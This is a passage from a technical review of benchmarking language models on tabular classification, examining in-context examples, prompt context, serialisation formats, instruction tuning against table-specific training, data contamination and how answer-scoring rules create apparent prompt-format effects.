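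Names and descriptions matter less once a prompt contains examples. The advantage of having both over having neither fell from 0.103 with no examples to 0.032 with 64 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.137 to 0.026 for Qwen3-14B. Subtracting this advantage from the scores above gives an idea of how many examples the context can replace:

```
Qwen3-14B
names and description, no examples:            0.733
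neither, 8 examples:          0.774 − 0.061 =  0.713
neither, 16 examples:         0.784 − 0.036 =  0.748
```

For Qwen3-14B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, real column names and a sentence or two of description raised scores as much as adding somewhere between 8 and 16 examples. A description takes a minute to write, and a test with few examples can underestimate a model if it leaves the description out.

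With 64 examples, GPT-4o-mini did better with neither column names nor a task description than with only one of them. Grushina and colleagues suggest that partial context interferes with the examples. A model told that the task is about diabetes might, for instance, guess wrongly which unnamed column is glucose and give that guess more weight than the examples. But the effect is clearest for one model, in a setting where even complete context adds only 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.038. With no examples, one piece of context was never worse than none for any of the five models.

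### Formats that also hide the names

Grushina and colleagues also ranked five serialisations and concluded that format is secondary. The five were HTML, Markdown, a list of "name = value" pairs, and versions of the Markdown and the list with placeholders instead of column names. So part of what they call a format effect is the effect of hiding the names.

They ranked the serialisations on 32 datasets, the 24 established ones and the 8 with free text, using no examples. These are the mean ranks, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

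| Serialisation | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| Name and value list | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| List, names hidden | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Markdown, names hidden | 3.81 | 3.31 |

The three formats with real names have mean ranks within 0.6 of each other for both models, and their order differs between the models. If all five serialisations were equally good, the difference between any two mean ranks would have a standard error of about 0.4, so these three are practically tied. For GPT-4o-mini, Markdown has the best mean rank, but the name and value list came first on more datasets (34% against 25%).

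Separating out the hidden names therefore strengthens the claim that format is secondary, at least for these two models. But ranks don't measure the size of a difference, so a format that wins by 0.001 on every dataset gets the same rank as one that wins by 0.1. Grushina and colleagues write that the differences in ROC-AUC were consistently smaller than the effect of context, but they don't give the scores for each format.

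### What an example can supply

When four examples raise a model's score by 0.04, the model may not have learned anything about pumps or patients from them. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) separated four features of examples: the pairing of each input with its correct label, the kind of text used as input, the set of possible labels, and the input-then-label layout. On the tasks it studied, whether the labels were correct made little difference to how much the examples raised scores.

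If an example mainly shows the form of the answer, its effect should depend heavily on how the answer is extracted, as in a result from Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B school maths problems, with solved examples that ended in four hash marks and the answer. They marked its responses in two ways, by looking for the hash marks and by asking the model to state its final number.

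| Examples | Looking for hash marks | Asking for the final number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Under the first rule, the model's score rose greatly between the first example and the sixteenth because the model learned to type hash marks, not because it got better at maths. It already solved 88.6% of the problems with no examples.

Examples can also show what the labels mean. If a prompt contains only "0 or 1", one example of each class may be enough to show which is which. The gain should then come almost immediately, and it should be small when a description has already explained the labels. This fits the results in TabLens, where the gains come early and are smaller when the prompt has context. Some of these gains would probably have been larger before the score replacement, because an example that corrects a reversed ranking could raise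 a model's score from 0.35 to 0.65, and the replacement counts both scores as 0.65.

If a model learns from the examples that only one pump in ten fails, it can predict failure less often. That may raise its accuracy considerably while leaving its ROC-AUC unchanged, because lowering every probability by the same factor doesn't change their order. A gain in accuracy without a gain in ROC-AUC therefore suggests that the model has learned the class frequencies and little else.

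Finally, the model may use the examples to learn the rule that connects the columns to the label. If so, its score should keep rising as examples are added, even when the columns have no meaningful names. The artificial datasets in TabLens test this well because nothing else in the prompt can help. With 5 inputs, 16 examples raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.602 to 0.748, so it was learning a simple rule from the examples. With 10 inputs, 16 examples raised it only from 0.562 to 0.579, and none of the gains with 10 or more inputs were statistically significant.

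Language models can also fail to use a rule that the prompt makes nearly explicit. For each test patient, Slack and Singh found the four most similar patients with a known diagnosis. A simple statistical method that predicted from these four patients had an F1 of 0.93. When they gave Flan-T5 the same four patients as examples, together with the medical instructions, it had an F1 of 0.77.

Grushina and colleagues tested prompts that included the labelling rules. They had language models invent 24 datasets and three if-then rules for each, such as "if glucose is above 120 and BMI is above 30, the patient has diabetes", and labelled a row positive if any of the three applied. Qwen3-14B scored 0.645 with only the rules, 0.665 with only the task description and 0.862 with both. Adding 16 examples to the combined prompt lowered its score slightly, to 0.843, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.779 to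 0.818.

The paper concludes that rules help only when the prompt also provides context. This may be because the prompts without context also hid the column names, as the paper's context-free prompts do, which would make a rule about glucose useless to a model that saw only x1 and x2. The score of 0.862 is more surprising, because a few lines of code would have scored 1 if the prompt contained the same rules that produced the labels. The models could answer only with a single 0 or 1, so they could not write out a check of the three rules one at a time.

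### When examples lower the score

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested six instruction-tuned models with and without examples, and found an early sign that examples can lower scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard tasks with complicated instructions, three examples raised every model's score, by between 4.4 and 19.0 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, five examples changed most scores by less than 2 points, but OPT-IML's score fell by 2.7. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a loss of that size is unlikely to be chance. Chia and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions need little explanation and that OPT-IML's developers had optimised it for prompts without examples.

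Examples can hurt newer models more, because many of them reason step by step unless something in the prompt discourages it. Mathstral, a 2024 model specialised in maths, solved 83.8% of Pushkin and colleagues' problems with no examples, but at most 74.2% with human-written solutions as examples. With its own correct solutions as examples, it solved 83.6%. The human solutions apparently steered it away from an approach that suited it. Llama 3.1 8B, which often gave an answer before reasoning, rose from 67.3% to 80.3% with human examples. Starting its response with "Let's think step by step" instead worked just as well (81.4%).

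The examples in most tabular tests contain only a row and its label, with no working. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that three examples with bare answers notably lowered scores on maths and science, probably because the models imitated the short answers and skipped their reasoning. The same kind of example improved question answering and summarisation for most models. TabLens can't detect this harm because its prompts, with or without examples, allow only 0 or 1 as output.

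Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed on whether examples help strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that prompts with worked examples rarely beat prompts without them, and suggests that the examples mainly align the format of the output. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), examples raised weaker models' scores by up to 29 points and hardly affected most of the best models, but Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8 points. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about deliberately altered versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the alteration.

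The best counterexample also comes from DeepSeek-R1. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention among customers, so a model can't find it by reasoning from first principles. Many tabular labels also depend on convention, such as what a particular bank counts as a "good" credit risk, so examples may be worth including even for a model that reasons well.

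There is less evidence on tables. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) found that Mistral-7B's performance on tabular classification rose at first and then declined after 16 examples, but Mistral-7B is an old and small model. The most direct test of reasoning models comes from Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*. They used 32 datasets, removed the column names, and gave o3-mini and GPT-5 mini between 8 and 512 examples. For comparison, they used a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) and TabICL, a specialised network similar to TabPFN. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

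| Examples | o3-mini | GPT-5 mini | Random forest | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| 64 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 80.9 |

All four methods started within about two points of each other. With 64 times as many examples, o3-mini gained 1.8 points and the random forest gained 18.6. The extra examples did little harm to the reasoning models here, but the models didn't use most of the information in them.

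The set-up may explain part of this. The prompts asked for predictions for about 50 rows at once, and Dong and colleagues note that large batches lead to more errors in following instructions, particularly in smaller open models. A model with a Python tool could also fit a random forest to the same rows. o3-mini and GPT-5 mini were small models even in 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

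Still, the text format doesn't seem to be what keeps scores low. Dong and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on about three million synthetic prediction tasks. With the same kind of prompt and 512 examples, its score rose from 60.1% to 75.3%.

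## What instruction tuning adds: Llama-3-8B with and without tabular training

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, further training on synthetic tables raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15 points with the same kind of prompt. A model may make a gain like this because it has become better at finding patterns in rows, or because it has learned how to answer this kind of question, which it could perhaps have learned without training on tables. Gorla and Puduppully tried to separate these explanations for Tabula-8B.

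Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, made Tabula-8B by further training Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They filtered 627 million tables from web pages and GitHub, a site where programmers share files, down to a collection of 4.2 million called T4. For each table, a program picked a suitable column at random, and the model learned to predict its value from the rest of the row. For the West pump, the prompt would look roughly like this:

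```
Predict the value of failed: yes / no
The pump is West. The hours is 700.
What is the value of failed? yes / no
```

With 1 to 32 in-context examples, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 points more accurate than XGBoost (a standard decision-tree method) and an early version of TabPFN, each given the same number of labelled rows. Gardner and colleagues took this as evidence that what the model had learned from web tables carried over to new tables.

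### Four models from one base

Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with its base model and with two models that they trained from the same base.

| Model | Training added to Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None |
| Alpaca | About 50,000 general instructions, with no tables |
| Alpaca+Q | The same, plus 10,000 table rows whose answers are ranges of numbers |
| Tabula-8B | About 8 billion tokens of rows from T4 |

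Comparing Llama-3-8B with Alpaca measures the effect of general instruction tuning, since Alpaca was trained on requests such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Comparing Alpaca with Alpaca+Q measures the effect of training on one unusual answer format. Comparing Tabula-8B with the Alpaca models measures the effect of training on millions of tables.

This last comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tabular training, because Tabula-8B was trained directly from the base model, for far longer than Alpaca, and every item in its training was itself a kind of instruction. Alpaca's score therefore indicates how well a model can do without tabular training, but not how much of Tabula-8B's improvement came from learning to follow instructions.

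All the models received the same rows with four in-context examples, and only the template around the rows differed.

### Two percentages from the same scores

These are the averages, in per cent, on the 119 datasets with two or more ordinary categories as answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Lift | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.7 | −9.4 | 75.6 |
| Alpaca | 58.6 | +1.6 | 60.5 |
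| Tabula-8B | 63.5 | +6.5 | 50.4 |

Gorla and Puduppully report that instruction tuning without tables "recovers" 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance, and also that it accounts for 69% of the improvement over the base model. Both figures come from the accuracy column:

```
share of Tabula-8B's accuracy:      58.6 / 63.5                     = 92%
share of the gain over the base:    (58.6 − 47.7) / (63.5 − 47.7)   = 69%
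```

The first ratio starts from zero, but even the base model, which has no tabular training, scores far above zero. It recovers 75% of Tabula-8B's performance by this measure. A program that always gives the most common answer would average 57.0% on these datasets and recover 90%, so a figure of 92% is not very impressive. The second ratio starts from the base model's score, so it measures how much of the improvement a model can get without tabular training.

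A third way to compare the models is to measure from the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common class. Alpaca scores 1.6 points above this baseline and Tabula-8B scores 6.5 above it, so Alpaca's lift is about a quarter of Tabula-8B's. More than 9 of the 11 points that instruction tuning added only brought the model up to the baseline. The 4.9 points between Alpaca and Tabula-8B are all above it, so they may matter more than their 31% share of the gain suggests.

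The gains are uneven across datasets, however. Tabula-8B's median lift was 0.0 points and Alpaca's was −1.5, and Alpaca did at least as well as Tabula-8B on 38.7% of the datasets. Some of the largest gaps were on datasets that Gorla and Puduppully found in Tabula-8B's training corpus. When they removed five such datasets, Tabula-8B's mean lift fell to 4.3 and Alpaca's to 0.3.

But this only reduced the gap from 4.9 to 4.1 points. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that contamination explains the gaps that remain after instruction tuning, but their own figures don't support that for these 119 datasets, because the contamination they documented explains less than a point. There may be more contamination that they didn't find, or Tabula-8B may have learned something useful from its tables.

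One possibility is that the tabular-trained model learned to use in-context examples, because during training it could look back at earlier rows from the same table. When Gardner and colleagues trained a version that could see only one row at a time, it did not improve with up to eight examples and got worse with more. Alpaca had no such training. This skill can also help only a little with four examples, whereas Dong and colleagues measured their 15-point gain with 512. Their training tables were synthetic, so that gain could not have come from training on test rows from the web.

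### An unfamiliar answer format

On the other 46 datasets, the model had to name one of four ranges of numbers, each covering about a quarter of the rows. For a pump's running hours, the options might be "less than 200", "between 200 and 450", "between 450 and 800" and "greater than 800".

Gorla and Puduppully took the 10,000 extra examples for Alpaca+Q from 20 of these datasets and kept the other 26 for testing. The mean lifts on these quartile tasks were:

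| Model | Mean lift, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −16.7 |
| Alpaca | +5.6 |
| Alpaca+Q | +25.8 |
| Tabula-8B | +34.0 |

The most common range usually covers a little over a quarter of the rows, so a lift of −16.7 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 10%. Picking ranges at random would give about 25%. The base model most likely scored this low because many of its answers weren't any of the four ranges.

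On a dataset of Tesla share prices, Llama-3-8B scored 0.0%, Alpaca 39.9%, Alpaca+Q 76.5% and Tabula-8B 98.8%. A model that always chose one of the price ranges would probably get some right by chance, so the score of zero suggests that the base model was failing to give a valid range. The same problem can occur when the answers are ordinary categories. On a weather dataset, the base model scored 0.1% and Alpaca 60.4%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.8%.

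Evaluation prompts for base models usually contain examples, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains, but four were evidently not enough here. Gardner and colleagues had seen an even larger effect with no examples, when Llama-3-8B scored below random guessing and about 50 points below Tabula-8B. They suggested that the base model needed a few examples to understand the format. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly and finished with a special end marker. They had added that marker to Tabula-8B's vocabulary, so a model without their training could hardly have produced it unprompted.

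Practice with number ranges closed most of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B:

```
closed by Alpaca+Q:    25.8 − 5.6  = 20.2 points
whole gap:             34.0 − 5.6  = 28.4 points
share closed:          20.2 / 28.4 = 71%
```

Gorla and Puduppully then split the remaining 8.2 points by subject:

| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
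| Everything else | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Outside finance, the two models score the same, so ten thousand examples improved Llama-3-8B as much as billions of tokens of tables did. Both improvements are small, though, and both models score not far above what a constant answer would. Harder questions or more examples might separate them.

Alpaca+Q's extra training also used real rows with correct labels, so it supplied more than an answer format. Four of the 20 training datasets were about insurance, and on a test dataset of medical insurance prices, Alpaca+Q scored 83.4%, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for Alpaca. Alpaca+Q may have learned what drives insurance prices, and if the datasets overlap, it may have trained on some of the test rows. The 71% is therefore an upper estimate of what the answer format alone contributes. A cleaner control would use the same ranges with the labels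 shuffled.

The financial datasets are odd prediction tasks because the prompt nearly always contains the answer. In one, the model must choose the range that contains Bitcoin's closing price on a given day, and each row includes the adjusted closing price, which equals the closing price unless there has been a split or a dividend. For 27 May 2019 the adjusted price is 8,805.78, and one option is "between 7697.924072 and 20297.0288085". The model only has to pick the range that contains the adjusted price. Alpaca+Q could have learned to do this from the Roblox share prices in its training data.

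Tabula-8B may also have benefited from seeing test data during training. Gorla and Puduppully found that same Bitcoin record, including the closing price, in three parts of T4, and similar matches for Netflix, Yahoo and Tesla. They attribute Tabula-8B's 17.9-point lead on financial data to this contamination. But Tabula-8B also had far more training in putting numbers into ranges, which could produce the same lead. Slightly changing all the prices in the test rows would help decide between these explanations, since a model that uses the values in the row would still answer correctly.

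### High accuracy from a common answer

Tabula-8B scored 94.9% on stroke prediction, 8.5 points higher than Alpaca's 86.4%, but always predicting the majority class would also score 94.9%. In all, Tabula-8B had no positive lift on 65 of the 165 datasets.

Lift has a blind spot too, which is one reason Gorla and Puduppully also report Cohen's kappa. This measure compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy expected if it gave the same mix of answers at random:

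```
kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy)
```

Suppose 10 of 100 pumps fail, and a model predicts 12 failures, of which 6 are right. It also misses 4 failures, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as always answering "no". But its kappa is well above zero:

```
expected accuracy = 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90  = 0.804
kappa             = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49
```

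On strokes, Tabula-8B's kappa was 0.000, so its answers matched the correct ones no better than chance. Its lift was just as poor on a dataset of space missions, at 0.1 points, but its kappa there was 0.242. On the Uber trips, its kappa was 0.167 even though its lift was −8.7 points. The model was picking up some information about the rarer answers in these last two datasets, which lift alone would not have shown.

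Neither measure is common in this field. Gorla and Puduppully checked five other influential papers on models for tables and found that none compared its results with the majority-class baseline. One of the five, by Hegselmann and colleagues, used ROC-AUC, which is less easily inflated when one answer is common.

### Test rows in the training data

Contamination can also produce high scores on balanced datasets. One dataset covers 753 American women, and the task is to predict whether each is in the labour force. Tabula-8B scored 99.6%, almost 43 points above the baseline. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows in T4, with their labels. The copies had slightly different column names, such as "k618" for "kids618" (the number of children aged 6 to 18), so a search for identical tables would have missed them.

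Puduppully (2026) sums this case up as "memorization, not generalization" in the slides for a talk, *A Tale of Two Audits*. That is probably too confident. Tabula-8B trained on only about 8 billion of T4's roughly 100 billion tokens, so it may never have seen this table. The prompts also listed each woman's working hours and wage, and a woman with zero hours and no wage is unlikely to have a job. But plain Alpaca scored only about 70% from the same prompts, so a model won't necessarily use that clue. The 99.6% isn't good evidence of generalisation, but nobody has shown that it came from memory.

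The second example is a log of workouts on Peloton exercise bikes, where the model has to predict the day of the week from a row that includes the date. T4 doesn't seem to contain the log, so the dataset would pass an ordinary contamination check. But Gorla and Puduppully found one date from the test, 30 November 2021, paired with "Tuesday" 844 times in unrelated tables, including records of transit delays in Toronto. They call this task leakage. Tabula-8B scored 99.4% and could have answered by recalling such pairs.

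The T4-trained model probably didn't need T4 to match dates to weekdays. Alpaca+Q, which never trained on T4, scored 94.2%, while plain Alpaca scored 21.2%, the same as always naming the most common day. Llama-3-8B must already have had most of the knowledge needed for the task, and practice with a different answer format seems to have brought it out, so Alpaca's 21.2% seriously underestimated what the base model knew.

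Something similar happened with a dataset where the task is to predict a Pokémon's type. Tabula-8B scored 99.0%, and Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 and found all 98 Pokémon that Alpaca had got wrong. But Alpaca scored 88.2% and the base model 67.7%, against a baseline of 14.0%, so most of this knowledge came from Llama-3-8B's original training, which presumably included many pages about Pokémon.

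Gorla and Puduppully found contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest. They searched only among high-scoring datasets because T4 was too large to search completely. We don't know how often low-scoring datasets are contaminated, so we can't tell how much contamination raises scores in general.

Gardner and colleagues had checked all their datasets with a cruder method, comparing column names, and estimated that at most a third of their test tables might be in T4. Tabula-8B did slightly worse on those tables than on the rest, and its lead over XGBoost was larger on the tables confirmed to be absent. They suspect that their method mostly flagged tables with generic column names, which are harder to predict from. They don't appear to have published a reply to Gorla and Puduppully, so this check is the closest available substitute. The two results are compatible,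 since contamination could explain some of the near-perfect scores and still have little effect on the average.

Data from after a model's training cutoff gives a better test. *Generalization or Memorization?*, by Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, uses five datasets from before its language model's cutoff and six from after it. This approach also works for commercial models whose training data is secret. Researchers can also probe a model's memory directly, as in the test of Claude Opus 4.6 described later.

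### How much depends on the base model

Gorla and Puduppully studied one base model and one benchmark, and they suggest only as a conjecture that other table models have the same problems. Results from other models are more mixed. In their tests on telecommunications tables, Ezzakri and colleagues compared several table models with the general models they were built from. These are the accuracies in per cent:

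| Base model | Base score | Table model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 | TableGPT2-7B | 46.4 |
| | | Table-R1-Zero-7B | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.6 | TableGPT-R1 | 87.2 |
| | | STaR-8B | 88.2 |

Table-R1-Zero-7B gained 23.6 points, so training on tables can help a lot. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that this method carries over better to unfamiliar material. But the newer base model scored 40 points higher than the older one without special training on tables, and neither table model built on it outscored it. They scored 1.4 and 2.4 points lower, or 7 and 12 questions out of 500, so the differences may be chance.

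*TableGPT-R1* (2025) reports an average gain of 6.9% over Qwen3-8B on four kinds of table task. The gain may be real but limited to material similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues likewise found that table models did notably better on tables with several levels of headers, which are common in table benchmarks.

*Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the base model from that of the training data by training three base models of about 7 billion parameters on the data behind four existing table models. When trained on the data from one of these, TableLLM, OLMo reached 58.1% accuracy on a benchmark left out of the training, Phi 3 reached 63.3% and Mistral 64.3%. The original TableLLM, built on the older CodeLlama, scored 57.3%. Gardner and colleagues repeated a shorter version of their training on Llama 1,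 2 and 3, and each newer base model also produced a better table model.

Training on tables can also create the formatting problem that instruction tuning solves. Mistral scored 62.3% on TabFact's true-or-false questions before any table training. After Deng and colleagues trained it on TableLLM's data, it scored 11.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same training raised its accuracy on HiTab from 35.5% to 44.1%, so it hadn't lost the ability to read tables. It had most likely stopped giving its verdicts in a form that fit the marking rule.

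## When the scoring method produces the differences between prompts

A strict marking rule may explain why Mistral scored so far below guessing after its table training. Such a rule can also create a difference between two prompts if one leads a model to write "900" and the other "900 hours".

The research that established prompt format as a measurement problem used general text tasks, not tables. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changes as small as a colon or a space could move a model's accuracy by dozens of points.

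### A search through 320 formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates many layouts of the same prompt. It would treat these two as equivalent:

```
Pump: West
Fails:
```

```
PUMP - West || FAILS -
```

The grammar keeps the words the same and varies only the capital letters, the mark after each field name, the spacing between fields and the numbering of any answer options. A program called FormatSpread then estimates the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

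Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for a single task. FormatSpread makes do with 40,000 by concentrating on the formats most likely to be extreme:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, based on the results so far.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution, and test the format with the highest draw on a few more questions.
3. Update that format's distribution, and repeat until half the budget is gone.
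4. Spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

These are the spreads over 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Median spread | Largest spread | What counted as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 56.2 | The start of the written output |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 | 87.6 | The permitted label with the highest probability |

Sclar and colleagues recommended that evaluators report a range of scores across plausible formats. A spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as more formats are tested. But chance can't produce a gap of 87.6 points on 1,000 questions.

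Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by its written output because they had no access to its full probabilities. They scored the smaller open models both ways, and written output gave larger spreads between formats. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points using probabilities and between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, using written output. Accuracy on written output also correlated with the share of outputs that contained any permitted answer (0.64 to 0.96), so some formats were evidently changing whether the model gave a recognisable answer.

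One task in the paper asks the model to sort short passages by the type of stereotype or anti-stereotype they involve: gender, profession, race or religion. The same two formats appear in the paper's examples under both rules, apparently for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Format | Highest-probability label | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| "passage" and "answer", no colons | 82.6% | 33.2% |

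Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one scoring rule and lowered it by 28 points under the other. An evaluator who used only one rule would have drawn a confident conclusion about colons, and the other rule would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes. They wrote the whole prompt, including the instructions and examples, in each of four formats and tested four GPT models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo scored higher with Markdown, at 81.3% compared with 73.9% for JSON.

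They also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of the MMLU questions when they switched between Markdown and JSON. That seems too low to be the share of questions on which the model chose the same answer. With accuracies of 59.7% and 50.0% in the two formats, it would be right in both on about 30% of the questions even if its successes were unrelated, and successes normally overlap more than that. The comparison probably counted some differently worded versions of the same answer as different.

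The largest gap in the study came from incomplete answers, not from the scoring method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4-32k solved 76.2% with plain-text prompts and 22.0% with JSON prompts. When He and colleagues looked at the outputs, they found that with JSON the model usually explained its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. A better scoring rule could not have made those answers correct, but an instruction to finish the program might have.

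All these models are several generations old. The studies are still useful mainly because later researchers, including several who work on tables, cite them as evidence that format matters.

### The same prompts with a language model as judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On five benchmarks, they compared a conventional fixed scoring rule with a language-model judge, which is given the question and checks whether the model's output matches the reference answer. The sixth, SimpleQA, is a set of factual questions that had no fixed rule, so only the judge scored it.

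The largest change was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions. Under the fixed rule, which compared the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would give. Some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", which could explain this score. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the bare labels at that point will be tiny and nearly meaningless.

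Hua and colleagues also write that Gemma's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17 across the templates. That can't be right if the standard deviation was 0.005. For a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when the other ten scores all lie exactly halfway between the highest and the lowest:

```
smallest possible standard deviation = range / √(2 × 12)

range of 0.17:     0.17 / 4.9   = 0.035
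range of 0.017:    0.017 / 4.9  = 0.0035
```

A range of 0.17 would need a standard deviation at least seven times the reported one. The intended figure was probably 0.017, which fits the reported standard deviation. A separate table gives the standard deviation as 0.0046, which also supports the smaller range.

The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means identical rankings:

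| Benchmark | Fixed rule, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. Adding the three commercial models raises the agreement partly because they are clearly stronger, at least on ARC-Challenge, and so nearly always rank above the rest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended heavily on the template even when the judge marked the answers.

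To check the judge, three students marked 600 outputs from each benchmark: 50 questions under each of the 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (kappa 0.92), but less so on NarrativeQA (0.67), which has free-form questions about stories. For 73% of the questions, the students gave the same verdict under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness.

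That seems too generous, because by the students' own marking more than a quarter of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's average hardly moved, its answers to 14% of the questions changed between right and wrong. ToRR found the same pattern on tables. An earlier study, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also used a language model to extract the answers to maths problems, and still found that individual answers changed between right and wrong.

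On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models wrote answers only under the judge, not under the fixed rule, so the comparison changed both the scoring method and what was scored. A simple rule applied to the written answers might have worked nearly as well. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support this. There the fixed rule extracted the final answer and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the reference, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the rule or the judge. However, the MATH prompts also contained solved examples, which show a model how to present its answer, so the high correlation under the rule may not be due to the rule alone.

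### A correct table answer that scores zero

*TableVista* (2026), a benchmark of table questions, includes a typical case in its instructions to its judge. The reference answer is "713" and the model writes "713 thousand shares". Suppose that the table lists shares in thousands, so the true number is 713,000. Here is how three simple rules would mark this answer and three others:

| Output | Identical to "713" | Contains "713" | First number is 713 | Actually right |
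|---|---|---|---|---|
| 713 thousand shares | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 713,000 shares | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 713 shares | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,713 thousand shares | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the rules marks all four answers correctly. The strictest rejects both right answers, and the loosest accepts both wrong ones. *TableVista* first checks for an exact match and passes the failures to GPT-5-mini, with instructions to accept added units but reject coincidences such as "20" for "2". But GPT-5-mini isn't given the table, so unless the question mentions the unit, it can't detect that "713 shares" is too small by a factor of a thousand.

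Dates cause similar trouble. The survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Jan 1" and "01-01", and warns that comparisons between systems can be misleading when researchers standardise answers by different rules.

An error like this becomes a difference between prompts when the prompts lead to different wording. Suppose a model finds the right cell 80% of the time with both Markdown and JSON, but gives the bare number more often with Markdown:

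```
score = true accuracy × share of right answers that the rule accepts

Markdown:   0.80 × 0.95 = 76%
JSON:       0.80 × 0.60 = 48%
```

The evaluator would report a format effect of 28 points, and all of it would come from the marking.

Losses of this size do occur. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end their outputs with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared a conventional fixed rule with the verdicts of a separate language model, and split the points lost under the rule into two parts:

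| Model | Task | Points lost | Rule found no answer | Rule found it but marked it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Maths | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers from a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

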